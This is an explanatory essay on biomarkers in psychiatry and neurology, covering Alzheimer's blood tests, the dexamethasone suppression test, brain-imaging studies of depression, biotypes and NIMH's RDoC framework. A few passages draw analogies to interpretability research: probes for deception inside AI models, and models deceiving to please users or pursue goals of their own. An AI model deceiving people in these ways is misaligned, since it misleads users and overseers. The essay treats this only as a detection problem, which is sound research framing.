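The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease on 16 May 2025 (Alzheimer's Association, 2025). The Lumipulse test calculates the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid. The FDA reviewed results for 499 people with cognitive impairment. Among those who tested positive, 91.7% had amyloid plaques according to a scan or spinal fluid test, and 97.3% of those who tested negative did not. Slightly under 20% of the 499 had an indeterminate result and would need another test.

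These percentages are predictive values, and they would change in a population with fewer cases. If half of the definite results in the study were positive, the test would have a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 92%. If it worked equally well in a population where only 10% had plaques, a positive result would be correct 58% of the time. The FDA cleared the test only for people aged 55 and over who have signs and symptoms and are attending specialist care, and does not consider it suitable for screening or as the only basis for a diagnosis.

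A positive result also doesn't establish whether Alzheimer's is causing a patient's symptoms. Older people often have several brain diseases, and Jack and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can't know exactly how much each contributes to a patient's impairment. They describe a patient with stiff, slow movements and visual hallucinations who also tests positive for Alzheimer's. These symptoms suggest a different disease involving the protein alpha-synuclein, and the doctor has to judge how much each disease contributes. Head injuries and kidney problems can also raise some of the blood markers. Jack and colleagues therefore write that a biological diagnosis should "assist rather than supplant" the clinical evaluation.

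In all four conditions, doctors usually use symptoms to decide who gets a biological test. Screening people without symptoms is the use with the lowest requirements for a marker, but spinal taps are unpleasant, PET scans are expensive, and a larger share of positive results are false alarms when few people have the disease. Only the false-alarm problem applies fully to probes in AI models.

### Can someone have Alzheimer's disease without symptoms?

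The two main groups of experts disagree about whether a biological test is enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Jack and colleagues, a workgroup convened by the Alzheimer's Association, define the disease by its biology, so an abnormal result on one sufficiently accurate test for amyloid or early tau changes is enough for a diagnosis, even in someone with no memory problems. The International Working Group (IWG), a separate body of researchers and clinicians, also requires objective cognitive impairment. *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024) sets out the IWG's position. The IWG would describe most people with positive tests and no symptoms as "at risk".

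The dispute started before either paper came out, when the Alzheimer's Association presented a draft of the biological definition in July 2023. The draft met strong opposition, especially from the IWG, and the workgroup changed it slightly that October, according to the review *Alzheimer's disease*. The definition had also become broader than in the workgroup's 2018 research framework, which required abnormal results for both amyloid and tau. Under the 2024 criteria, an abnormal amyloid scan is enough.

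Both groups agree that many people with positive tests never develop dementia. Dubois and colleagues cite most of the estimates below, and the figure for Down syndrome comes from Jack and colleagues.

| People without symptoms | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 65-year-old men with a positive amyloid test | Alzheimer's dementia during their lifetime | 21.9% |
| Research volunteers with an abnormal amyloid test only | Mild cognitive impairment within 6 years | 17% |
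| People with amyloid and with tau on a PET scan | Progression within 7 years | 35% |
| People with Down syndrome | Dementia during their lifetime | 95% |
| People with certain inherited mutations | Alzheimer's symptoms during their lifetime | Close to 100% |

The studies measured different outcomes over different periods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a positive amyloid test means something different for a typical 65-year-old than for someone with one of the mutations. The man's risk of 21.9% is only 1.7 times that of a man of the same age with a negative test, whose risk is therefore about 13%. The risk is much higher when tau has spread through the outer layers of the brain. Dubois and colleagues use the term "presymptomatic" for people with that pattern and for people with the mutations or Down syndrome.

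False positives explain little of the gap between pathology and symptoms. Jack and colleagues examined autopsy records of people who had died without cognitive impairment but with enough plaques to produce an abnormal scan. Between 74% and 87% of them also had enough tangles to meet the usual pathological standard for Alzheimer's disease, so the tests were mostly detecting real changes in the brain.

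Jack and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the changes harmless. Many older people die of something else before symptoms have time to appear, and a slow-growing cancer is still cancer if the patient dies of a heart attack first. They point to Down syndrome, where plaques develop early in life and dementia nearly always follows. They also looked at 34 people who had an abnormal scan while well, later declined, and then had an autopsy, of whom 32 had the full pathology. The autopsy evidence is weak because it leaves out everyone who never declined, and the dispute is about those people.

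Dubois and colleagues reply that the comparison with cancer works for inherited Alzheimer's, which follows a fairly predictable course, but not for the common form. They prefer to compare amyloid with high cholesterol, which raises the risk of a heart attack without being heart disease. They also worry that, as tests for other brain proteins improve, a biological definition could lead doctors to diagnose two or three diseases in an old person who feels fine. That person might suffer considerable distress over a disease that never affects them.

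The definition also affects how researchers judge drugs. If amyloid defines the disease, a drug that removes amyloid appears to be treating it, whatever happens to the patient's memory. Dubois and colleagues note that gantenerumab cleared about as much amyloid as aducanumab, which the FDA had approved, but did not work clinically. They want prevention trials to show a benefit to people's thinking. This is probably their strongest argument, because a biological measure can accurately identify who has plaques and still be a poor guide to whether removing them helps.

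In practice, the two groups are closer than their definitions suggest. Both use the tests in people with cognitive impairment, and both advise against routine testing of people without symptoms. Jack and Frisoni, one from each group, nevertheless insist in a 2026 conference abstract, *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup*, that the differences are not "just semantics". The IWG's approach seems better for ordinary clinics, and a clinician takes the same view in the opinion article *From clinical judgment to biology*. Most patients told they have Alzheimer's disease will expect to lose their memory, and for a typical symptom-free 65-year-old that expectation would probably be wrong. The biological definition is more useful for research into what happens before symptoms begin.

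Jack and colleagues expect to drop their advice against testing healthy people if regulators approve a treatment for those who have biological signs of Alzheimer's but no symptoms. Eli Lilly is testing whether donanemab, which removes amyloid, lowers these people's risk of developing symptoms. The registry entry for *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists 2,996 participants and a completion date of November 2027. But success wouldn't settle how to define the disease, because doctors already treat high cholesterol without calling it heart disease.

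AI developers could face a similar disagreement if they found a pattern linked to deception inside a model that had never deceived anyone. Whether they called the model "deceptive" or "at risk" would matter less than knowing how often models with that pattern later deceive people. Alzheimer's researchers have spent years following patients to make comparable estimates.

### Why solved conditions tend to leave psychiatry

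Once researchers understand the biology of a mental illness, another specialty often takes over its treatment. Infectious disease specialists and neurologists now treat general paresis. Neurologists usually treat anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, and they share narcolepsy with sleep specialists. Alzheimer's disease has moved only partly to neurology. Neurologists conduct much of the biomarker research, but geriatric psychiatrists still diagnose and treat dementia.

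This makes psychiatry's record look worse than it is, because a specialty that tends to lose illnesses once researchers explain them will be left with mostly unexplained ones. A former member of the DSM's strategic committee writes in *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (Nautilus, 2026) that no psychiatric condition except Alzheimer's disease has a scientifically valid biomarker. But the DSM-5 has included low hypocretin among its criteria for narcolepsy since 2013. The claim is correct only if narcolepsy doesn't count as psychiatric, even though the DSM lists it.

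Counting these conditions as psychiatric would improve psychiatry's record but not change the overall picture, because most people who see a psychiatrist have depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or another disorder without a diagnostic biological test. The solved conditions were probably also easier, because researchers looking for their biology had something specific to find. In his 1906 lectures, Robertson already described general paralysis as having a well-defined course and visible brain damage, though he was wrong about its cause. Alzheimer's disease leaves plaques and tangles, narcolepsy type 1 involves the loss of one small group of cells, and a single kind of antibody causes anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis.

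## Why did tests for depression and schizophrenia stall?

Depression and schizophrenia leave no plaques in the brain, and no single antibody explains either. Researchers have still found many biological differences between patients and healthy people, and several groups have announced tests based on them. The first to attract wide interest was a hormone test for severe depression.

### The dexamethasone suppression test

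The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that stimulates the pituitary gland. The pituitary then releases another hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands to produce the stress hormone cortisol. Cortisol acts on the hypothalamus and pituitary to reduce its own production. Dexamethasone is a synthetic drug that acts like cortisol but is about 25 times as potent. In a healthy person, a late-evening dose keeps cortisol low for most of the next day.

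Since 1960, doctors have used dexamethasone to diagnose Cushing's syndrome. People with the syndrome have too much cortisol, often because of a tumour, and the drug fails to suppress it. *Cortisol and the Dexamethasone Suppression Test as a Biomarker for Melancholic Depression* (Schumacher and Santambrogio, 2023) reports that many of them are depressed, and that their mood generally improves when doctors lower their cortisol. Psychiatrists therefore had a good reason to study the cortisol system in depression.

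Bernard Carroll, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, studied melancholia, a severe depression that tends to recur, runs in families and leaves patients visibly slowed or agitated. Carroll, Feinberg and colleagues (1981) gave the dexamethasone suppression test to 368 psychiatric patients, 215 of whom had melancholia, and to 70 healthy people. Each person took 1 milligram of dexamethasone at 11 p.m. and gave blood at 4 p.m. and 11 p.m. the next day. The result was positive if either sample contained more than 5 micrograms of cortisol per decilitre. The test had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 96%, and the specificity was the same for healthy people as for patients with other psychiatric diagnoses. Positive results returned to normal when patients recovered. Lutz calls the paper "explosive" in *The Rise and Fall of the Dexamethasone Suppression Test*.

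Many other psychiatrists tried the test, and most of them got worse results. Schumacher and Santambrogio report averages that the psychiatrist Helmfried Klein calculated in 1987. The specificity was 93.6% in 15 studies of healthy people, close to Carroll's figure, but only 76% in 20 studies of psychiatric patients who did not have depression. In the ten studies that followed Carroll's procedure, it was even lower, at 69%, so variations in procedure don't explain the drop. Patients with schizophrenia, mania, anxiety disorders, alcoholism and dementia all tested positive more often than they should have. Weight loss, lack of sleep and stress can produce a positive result even in healthy people. Severe mental illness often involves all three, so the test may partly have measured how unwell people were.

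The loss of specificity made a positive result much less trustworthy to a doctor. The table shows the positive predictive value, assuming sensitivity stays at 67%.

| Specificity | Half of those tested have melancholia | A tenth of those tested have melancholia |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Carroll and colleagues) | 94% | 65% |
| 80% | 77% | 27% |
| 69% (Klein's average for Carroll's procedure) | 68% | 19% |

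Doctors would mostly have wanted the test for distinguishing melancholia from other kinds of depression, and it was poor at that too. In ten studies that made this comparison, 43% of patients with melancholia (also called endogenous depression) tested positive, as did 24% of patients with other kinds of depression. If half of a doctor's depressed patients had melancholia, a positive result would be correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

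The test was also unreliable. In a World Health Organization study at 13 centres, between 15% and 71% of depressed patients tested positive, depending on the centre, as did between 0% and 40% of healthy people. Part of the problem was measuring cortisol. When researchers compared 16 commercial kits with Carroll's method, a level that his method measured as 5 came out anywhere between 4.3 and 8.7 on the kits. People also break down dexamethasone at different speeds, so some patients tested positive because too little of the drug was left in their blood.

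Schumacher and Santambrogio think the test was judged unfairly. They blame DSM-III, which in 1980 put melancholia and milder depressions under one heading, so that later researchers often tested the wrong patients. Dwight Evans's study of 166 inpatients gives them some support. The test was positive in 14% of those with only some depressive symptoms, 48% of those with major depression but not melancholia, 78% of those with melancholia and 95% of those with psychotic depression, so it clearly detected something about severe depression. But a broad definition of depression can't explain why people with dementia or alcoholism also tested positive. The American Psychiatric Association rejected the test, and it never became a routine part of diagnosis.

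### How different are depressed people's brains?

Brain scans gave researchers a more direct view of the brain than hormone tests did, and they have published well over a thousand imaging studies comparing depressed with healthy people. Most of these studies were small. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) report in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* that a typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. They used three collections of scans from about 50,000 people to find out how much such studies can detect.

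"Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals", published in 2022, correlated brain measures with people's scores on cognitive tests and mental health questionnaires. The brain measures included the thickness of the cortex and the connectivity between regions, which is how closely activity in one region rises and falls with activity in another. In the main sample of 3,928 children aged nine and ten, the median correlation was 0.01, and only 1% of correlations were above 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a separate sample was 0.16, which accounts for under 3% of the variation in scores (the square of 0.16).

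Small studies had reported much larger correlations because weak ones rarely reach statistical significance in small samples. With 25 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.4 to pass the usual test of significance. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of that size detects it only if it happens to overestimate it at least fourfold. Marek and colleagues simulated studies with fewer than 500 participants and found that a significant result replicated in a second sample of the same size only about 5% of the time. With almost 2,000 participants, the figure was still only 25%.

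Other researchers have disputed how general this conclusion is. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, defend models that combine many brain measures, which Marek and colleagues had also found to be more robust than single measures. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argue that better designs can partly make up for smaller samples. Most of the people Marek and colleagues studied were not psychiatric patients, and a serious illness might involve larger brain differences than ordinary variation between children does.

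Brain scans apparently can't reliably distinguish people with depression from healthy people. *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Leenings and colleagues) compared 861 people who had or had previously had depression with 948 healthy people, all scanned under the same procedures in one of two German cities. To give the scans a favourable test, the study used the single measure from each type of scan that differed most between the two groups, which tends to exaggerate the difference. Even so, the two groups' values overlapped by 87% to 95%. Using these measures to guess which group someone was in gave an accuracy of 54% to 56%, compared with 50% by chance. Restricting the comparison to people with acute or chronic depression hardly changed the results.

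A pattern across many measures might still reveal what no single one does. To find out, Winter, Blanke and colleagues, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, trained and tested 2.4 million machine-learning models on 1,801 people from the same project. The accuracies ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, and combining all the types of scan didn't help. Questionnaires did better. One about maltreatment in childhood and another about support from friends and family each identified about 71% of people correctly. (Depression may colour how people answer such questions, so part of that accuracy could be an effect of the illness.)

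Earlier machine-learning studies had reported much higher accuracies, again mostly because they were small. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2019) reports an accuracy of 61% for a model trained on scans from 1,868 people. Some samples of 20 people drawn from the same data gave accuracies of up to 95%. If many groups run small studies and publish the best results, their field will therefore seem to have a working test when it doesn't.

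Winter, Blanke and colleagues also asked whether unreliable diagnoses were hiding a better result. If psychiatrists put some people in the wrong group, even a good model will disagree with them. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

The best single type of scan had an accuracy of 61.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between the model's predictions and the diagnoses. The researchers took the reliability of the diagnoses to be 0.28, the kappa for depression in the DSM-5 field trials. Correcting for this by dividing 0.23 by √0.28 gives about 0.43, or an accuracy of about 72%. The researchers don't consider this a substantial improvement, which seems slightly harsh. But the correction is probably too large, because their own diagnoses came from structured interviews, which tend to be more reliable than the diagnoses in the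 field trials. The same correction would also raise the estimated accuracy of the questionnaires.

### The four biotypes of depression

Perhaps depressed people's brains differ from healthy ones in several distinct ways, which cancel out when researchers average across patients. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for subgroups of patients with similar differences, or biotypes. For each person, they measured about 33,000 connections between 258 brain regions. They kept the connections that correlated best with symptoms in 220 patients, then searched for a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlated with each other as strongly as possible.

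This gave two patterns of connectivity, one related to loss of pleasure and slowed movement and the other to anxiety and insomnia. Grouping the patients by how strongly they showed each pattern produced four clusters, or biotypes. Scans could distinguish patients in these biotypes from healthy people with a sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%, including people whose data had not been used to define the biotypes. Among 154 patients who received transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses, the biotypes also predicted who would improve. Such predictions would be valuable to doctors even if nobody knew what caused the biotypes.

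Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure with 187 Dutch patients. Like the original team, they found extremely high correlations between connectivity and symptoms, 0.99 for the first pair of patterns and 0.97 for the second. In patients they had left out when calculating the weights, the correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07 on average.

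The original method was likely to produce high correlations whatever the data. Dinga and colleagues had about 37,000 connections to choose from, and they followed the original study in keeping those that best matched the patients' symptoms. That left about 1.3 patients for every variable in the next step, when textbooks recommend at least 10. With so many weights to adjust, the method can fit almost any data. The researchers also shuffled the symptoms, so that each patient's scan was paired with someone else's answers, and reran the whole procedure 1,999 times. Correlations as high as 0.99 were common in the shuffled data.

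The clusters were also unreliable. Clustering methods always produce clusters, even when the data vary continuously. Dinga and colleagues' data divided best into three clusters, but random data without clusters often divided just as well. Leaving out a single patient moved others from one cluster to another.

This is strong evidence against the method but weaker evidence against the biotypes. Drysdale and colleagues' patients were in an active episode of depression that had resisted treatment, whereas 30% of the Dutch patients were not depressed when scanned and a quarter had only an anxiety disorder. Dinga and colleagues also acknowledge that the original biotypes had similar symptoms in a second group of patients, which would be surprising if the link between brain and symptoms were due to chance. They did not try to replicate the most useful claim, which was a prediction of who benefits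 from magnetic stimulation. Researchers have since defined other biotypes from brain circuits chosen in advance.

### Tests that reached the market

Some companies started selling tests before researchers had settled any of this. In 2010, Rules-Based Medicine launched VeriPsych, a blood test for schizophrenia that measured 51 proteins and other molecules. Its reported sensitivity and specificity were both 83%. At those rates, a positive result would have been correct 83% of the time if half the people tested had schizophrenia, but only 35% of the time if a tenth of them did.

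These figures came from a respectable number of people. *A New Blood-Based Diagnostic Aid for Schizophrenia*, a report by clinicians who tried the test, mentions more than 500 patients in the development phase and more than 800 in the validation phase. But the clinicians, whose patient had already had schizophrenia for five years, were unsure how useful the test was.

Wehler and Preskorn (2016) tested VeriPsych independently. They sent the company blood from 25 people with chronic schizophrenia and 50 healthy people without revealing which was which, and the test wrongly flagged many of the healthy people. The company had measured the test's accuracy mainly on people with recent-onset paranoid schizophrenia, most of whom had never taken antipsychotic drugs. That difference might explain why the test missed people with chronic schizophrenia, but it can't explain why it flagged healthy people.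 *Fibroblast Growth Factor 9 as a Potential Biomarker for Schizophrenia* reports that the company withdrew the test partly because of its poor specificity and partly because it cost $2,500. The paper proposes a different blood marker, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 86%, also for distinguishing patients from healthy people.

Depression has had similar products. The Carlat Report's *Using Psychiatric Biomarkers in Your Practice* describes MDDScore, a blood test from Ridge Diagnostics that measured nine proteins. EDIT-B, a more recent test from the French company Alcediag, has the more useful aim of distinguishing bipolar disorder from ordinary depression. It measures chemical changes to RNA in the blood. The distinction matters because people with bipolar disorder often first see a doctor when they are depressed, and antidepressants alone can make some of them manic. In 2022,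 the company's researchers reported a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 85% among 255 patients. If a fifth of the depressed patients in a clinic had bipolar disorder, a positive result would be correct about 60% of the time. That could justify asking more carefully about past manic episodes, but not diagnosing bipolar disorder.

Research on new markers continues, with uneven results. *Machine learning for immune biomarkers in severe mental illness*, a 2026 review, covers 43 studies of depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Diagnostic accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The studies averaged about 270 participants, so some of the highest scores may fall in larger samples, as scores for brain scans did.

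### One label, many causes

Small samples explain why so many promising tests later failed, but not why the large studies found so little, since a large sample should make a real difference easier to see.

One likely reason is that each diagnosis groups together people whose illnesses have different causes. Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse found more than 1,000 different combinations of symptoms among about 3,700 depressed patients in an American treatment study, and only about 2% of the patients had the most common combination. Different symptoms don't prove different causes, but there are also hints of biological variety. Gordon Parker and colleagues tested three hormone systems in 40 inpatients with melancholia and found that 80% had an abnormality in at least one system, but only 5% had abnormalities in all three.

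If a diagnosis covers several illnesses, even an excellent test for one of them can look useless. Suppose that a fifth of people with depression have a particular biological fault, and that a test detects it every time but also flags 5% of everyone else. As a test for depression, it would have a sensitivity of only 24%, and researchers would probably discard it. In Ivey's 1913 survey, for example, only 17 of the 706 psychiatric patients had general paresis. A perfect test for paresis would have flagged just 2% of the patients, making it a very poor test for "insanity".

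The labels people apply to AI models may have the same problem. A model might say something false because it is playing a character, trying to please the user, or pursuing a goal of its own. If these involve different computations, a probe for "deception" in general could perform poorly even though a probe for one of them could work well.

Conversely, different diagnoses share the same markers. The dexamethasone test was positive in patients with half a dozen other disorders, and C-reactive protein is raised in both schizophrenia and depression. *Multimodal Abnormalities of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that earlier analyses, which pooled many brain-imaging studies, had found no consistent abnormalities in depression except ones that also occur in other disorders.

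Most researchers compare patients only with healthy volunteers, so they can easily miss that different disorders share a marker. Doctors rarely need a blood test to tell a severely depressed person from a healthy one. They have more difficulty telling depression from bipolar disorder, or schizophrenia from a mood disorder with psychosis, and a marker that both conditions share doesn't help them do that.

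### Can a test beat the diagnosis it is scored against?

Even a perfect biological test would look flawed when scored against psychiatrists' diagnoses. Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 have an illness, and that psychiatrists correctly classify 80% of the people with it and 80% of those without it. A biological test that is right about all 1,000 people will disagree with the psychiatrists about 200 of them. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 80%, because each of the psychiatrists' errors would be counted as an error by the test. A test that reproduced the psychiatrists' diagnoses, including the mistakes, would score 100% on both measures even though it would add nothing to their diagnoses.

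Critics of the dexamethasone test pointed to patients with schizophrenia who tested positive. Schumacher and Santambrogio reply that some of those patients probably had a misdiagnosed mood disorder. They could be right, but the same argument could defend a bad test. The psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman asked at the time how anyone could validate a marker of endogenous depression without a valid definition of the illness.

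*Validation of four definitions of melancholia by the dexamethasone suppression test* used the hormone test to judge the definitions. Among 49 depressed inpatients, the test's sensitivity was between 39% and 48% depending on the definition, and its specificity was between 80% and 100%. The paper concluded that all four definitions were valid, though DSM-III's had the lowest specificity. But other psychiatrists were using the same kinds of definition to judge whether the test was valid. If the test and the definitions are validated against each other, good agreement shows only that they are related, and poor agreement doesn't show which is at fault.

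Carroll wrote in 1985 that a fair assessment of his test would have to wait for studies of how patients fared and how they responded to treatment. Alzheimer's researchers could check scans against autopsies, and sleep specialists could check their tests by waiting to see who developed cataplexy. No autopsy can confirm depression, so a test for it has to be checked against what happens to patients later.

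Shitij Kapur, Anthony Phillips and Thomas Insel built a research strategy on this idea in *Why has it taken so long for biological psychiatry to develop clinical tests and what to do about it?* (2012). Insel was then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, which had recently launched RDoC, a framework for studying mental functions across diagnoses. The three recommended that researchers look for biological subgroups of patients whose outlook or treatment needs differ, instead of tests that reproduce existing diagnoses, and confirm those subgroups in large studies that follow people over time. Cancer doctors already work this way. After a breast cancer diagnosis, testing the tumour for the protein HER2 helps to predict whether the drug trastuzumab will work.

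This strategy largely solves the circularity problem. If a scan and a psychiatrist are both used to predict which patients will recover on a drug, researchers can wait for the outcomes, and the scan can prove more accurate. One such result was that the biotypes appeared to predict who benefits from magnetic stimulation. A trial that assigned treatments by biotype would test them much better than another search for clusters. But judging recovery still depends on behaviour, because doctors decide whether a depressed patient has recovered mainly by asking about the same symptoms that led to the diagnosis.

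### What if there is no common fault to find?

All these explanations assume that a biological fault underlies each illness, or at least each subgroup of patients. Denny Borsboom, Angélique Cramer and Annemarie Kalis challenge this assumption in *Brain disorders? Not really* (2019). In most of medicine, symptoms occur together because they have a common cause. A lung tumour can cause both coughing and chest pain, and removing it may stop both. Borsboom and colleagues argue that in many mental disorders the symptoms occur together because they cause one another.

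Someone who loses a job may start sleeping badly. They become too tired to see friends or concentrate on job applications. They begin to feel worthless, and lie awake worrying about it. After a few months, they may meet the criteria for depression, and the symptoms may keep each other going even if they find another job. Every step involves the brain, but there may be no single fault behind all the symptoms for a scan to detect. Two people might also reach the same state by different routes.

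Borsboom and colleagues add that some of these links depend on what a person's thoughts are about. Someone may stay indoors because they believe that the neighbours are spying on them. A scan that recorded every detail of that person's brain activity would explain the behaviour only after someone interpreted it in terms of the belief. They also point out that some links run through the outside world, as when a person gambles, falls into debt and gambles again to try to repay it.

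If this theory is right, the search for a biomarker of depression was bound to fail, however large the samples. It could still make sense to look for biological markers of individual symptoms such as insomnia, or of how easily one symptom leads to another. The theory also fits the finding that questionnaires about people's lives identify depression better than brain scans do.

But the evidence for this theory is limited. Much of it consists of correlations between symptoms, and a common cause can produce exactly the same correlations as a network of mutual causes. The theory is also clearly wrong for some conditions. A doctor in 1890 could have plausibly explained how the delusions, confusion and poor judgement of general paresis caused one another, but syphilis caused all three.

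Treating one symptom and watching the others is a better test. In a trial with 3,755 university students who had insomnia, Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2017) offered half of them an online sleep therapy. Those students slept better and had slightly less paranoia and slightly fewer hallucinations than the others. Poor sleep seems to be one cause of these experiences, as a network theory would predict. But because the effects were small and most of the students did not have a psychotic illness, the trial leaves open whether symptoms sustain one another strongly enough to keep someone ill with schizophrenia.

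## What happened when research was reorganised around brain circuits?

By 2008, the leaders of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) had come to see psychiatric diagnoses as an obstacle to research. NIMH is the world's largest funder of mental health research, and many of the scientists it funded were comparing people who met the DSM's criteria for a disorder with people who didn't. If a diagnosis covers several different illnesses, such a comparison may find little, however good the scanner is. The institute's 2008 strategic plan therefore called for new research classifications "based on dimensions of observable behavior and neurobiological measures". NIMH announced the resulting system, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), in January 2010, with Bruce Cuthbert as its coordinator.

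### How RDoC works

Most psychiatric researchers had started with a diagnosis and looked for its biology. Under RDoC, they start with an ordinary mental function, such as reacting to danger or learning from rewards, and measure how it varies across people, from the healthy to the severely ill. Only then do they ask how the variation relates to symptoms. NIMH sorts these functions into six domains:

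- negative valence systems, which respond to threat, loss and frustration
- positive valence systems, which respond to rewards
- cognitive systems, such as attention, memory and language
- social processes, such as attachment and understanding other people
- arousal and regulatory systems, including sleep and the body clock
- sensorimotor systems, which plan and control movement (a later addition)

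Each domain contains several functions, and each function is a row in a table called the RDoC matrix. The columns are "units of analysis", the levels at which researchers can measure a function, from genes to self-report. An extra column lists suitable experimental tasks. These are some of the entries for acute threat, or fear, in the January 2022 version.

| Unit of analysis | Examples for acute threat |
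|---|---|
| Genes | None listed |
| Molecules | Cortisol, serotonin, GABA |
| Cells | Pyramidal cells, GABA-releasing cells |
| Circuits | Amygdala, hypothalamus, insula |
| Physiology | Heart rate, sweating, startle, pupil size |
| Behaviour | Freezing, avoidance, facial expression |
| Self-report | Fear survey, ratings of distress |
| Tasks | Fear conditioning, breathing air rich in carbon dioxide |

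The gene column was also empty for every other function. Earlier versions had named particular genes, but large genetic studies had since undermined many such claims.

In a typical fear-conditioning study, a researcher might recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnosis. Each person watches two shapes appear on a screen and gets a mild electric shock after one of them. Most people soon sweat and startle more when they see that shape. The researcher then stops the shocks and records how quickly the reaction fades, while a scanner measures activity in the amygdala and the participants rate their fear. The reaction might last unusually long in some people. If these people included patients with phobias, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, the researcher would have found a similarity between them that their diagnoses don't capture.

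NIMH still intended researchers to measure behaviour, which has its own column beside circuits in the RDoC matrix. But RDoC also assumed that mental disorders are disorders of brain circuits, and Borsboom and colleagues reject that assumption.

The matrix also has no rule for what to do when measures in different columns conflict, as they often do. Lisa McTeague and Peter Lang asked patients with various anxiety disorders to imagine frightening scenes, and measured how strongly they blinked at a sudden noise. In their 2012 review of this work, patients with a single phobia had the strongest startle reflex. Those with widespread, long-lasting anxiety had the weakest, although they reported the most distress. A researcher who treated the reflex as the standard measure of fear would conclude that the most distressed patients were the least afraid. More likely, the reflex and the patients' reports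 measure different things, and a doctor would need both.

### Insel's break with the DSM

RDoC attracted little public attention until 29 April 2013, a few weeks before the DSM-5 came out, when NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, called the DSM "at best, a dictionary" in a blog post. He credited it with getting clinicians to use the same words in the same way, but said it lacked validity. NIMH would therefore steer its research away from DSM categories. For example, a clinical trial might recruit all the patients in a mood clinic rather than only those who met the criteria for major depression.

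Kupfer, the head of the DSM-5 task force, replied within days in *Chair of DSM-5 Task Force Discusses Future of Mental Health Research* (2013). He didn't dispute that biological tests would be better, but pointed out that psychiatrists had anticipated them since the 1970s, had been promising them to patients for decades, and were "still waiting."

On 13 May, Insel and Jeffrey Lieberman, the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association, issued a joint statement to calm the dispute. They agreed that the DSM contained the best information available for diagnosing patients, but that researchers needed something more. Insel had already written that RDoC was a framework for research, not a set of diagnostic criteria, and Cuthbert told Scientific American that it would not replace the DSM. Doctors therefore carried on as before, and RDoC affected researchers applying for grants.

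Insel left NIMH in 2015. In 2017, he told *Wired* that in 13 years as director he had helped scientists publish "lots of really cool papers", at a cost he put at about $20 billion. He did not think this had reduced suicides or hospital stays, or improved recovery for the tens of millions of people with mental illness.

Insel's admission is often misread as a verdict on RDoC. The sum he cited is close to NIMH's entire budget for those 13 years, and RDoC existed for only the last five or so. He had said something very similar in 2013, when he told *Time* that he saw no fall in suicide or in the prevalence of mental illness, and he used this to argue for abandoning DSM categories. National suicide rates are also a harsh test of laboratory research, because they depend partly on whether people can get treatment. Insel came to think that access to treatment was the bigger problem, and his 2022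 book *Healing* is largely about getting existing treatments to the people who need them.

### Three biotypes of psychosis

The best evidence that biology can divide patients more sensibly than diagnosis can comes from research on psychosis. The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), a group of North American research centres, began work in 2007, before RDoC, but follows the same logic. Over 13 years, the researchers recruited more than 1,900 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, or schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania. They also tested more than 900 healthy people. Aftab describes the work in *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum* (Psychiatry at the Margins).

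The main measurements were a set of cognitive tests, a test of stopping a movement already under way, eye-movement tasks, and recordings of the brain's electrical response to sounds. The researchers combined 44 such measures into nine composite scores. They then grouped the patients using k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Statistical checks indicated three groups in every analysis.

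| | Biotype 1 | Biotype 2 | Biotype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in first and second samples | 263 and 277 | 222 and 208 | 226 and 232 |
| Cognition | Poor | Poor | Near normal |
| Brain activity | Weak responses, quiet background | Excessive background activity | Near normal |
| Inhibiting movements | Less impaired than in biotype 2 | Worst of the three | Near normal |
| Largest diagnosis | Schizoaffective disorder (42%) | Schizophrenia (37%) | Bipolar disorder (49%) |

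Each biotype included patients with all three diagnoses. Patients in biotypes 1 and 2 did about equally badly on cognitive tests, but their brains were abnormal in opposite ways. In biotype 1 the brain responded too weakly to sounds, while in biotype 2 there was too much background activity for the response to stand out.

These groups are much more stable than Drysdale's biotypes of depression. The B-SNIP researchers repeated the clustering in a second sample, collected years later, and the average profiles of the three groups were almost identical (a correlation of 0.95). When they applied the rule from one sample to patients in the other, about 89% were assigned to the same biotype as before. Individuals' scores were also stable over a year, and medication explained almost none of the differences.

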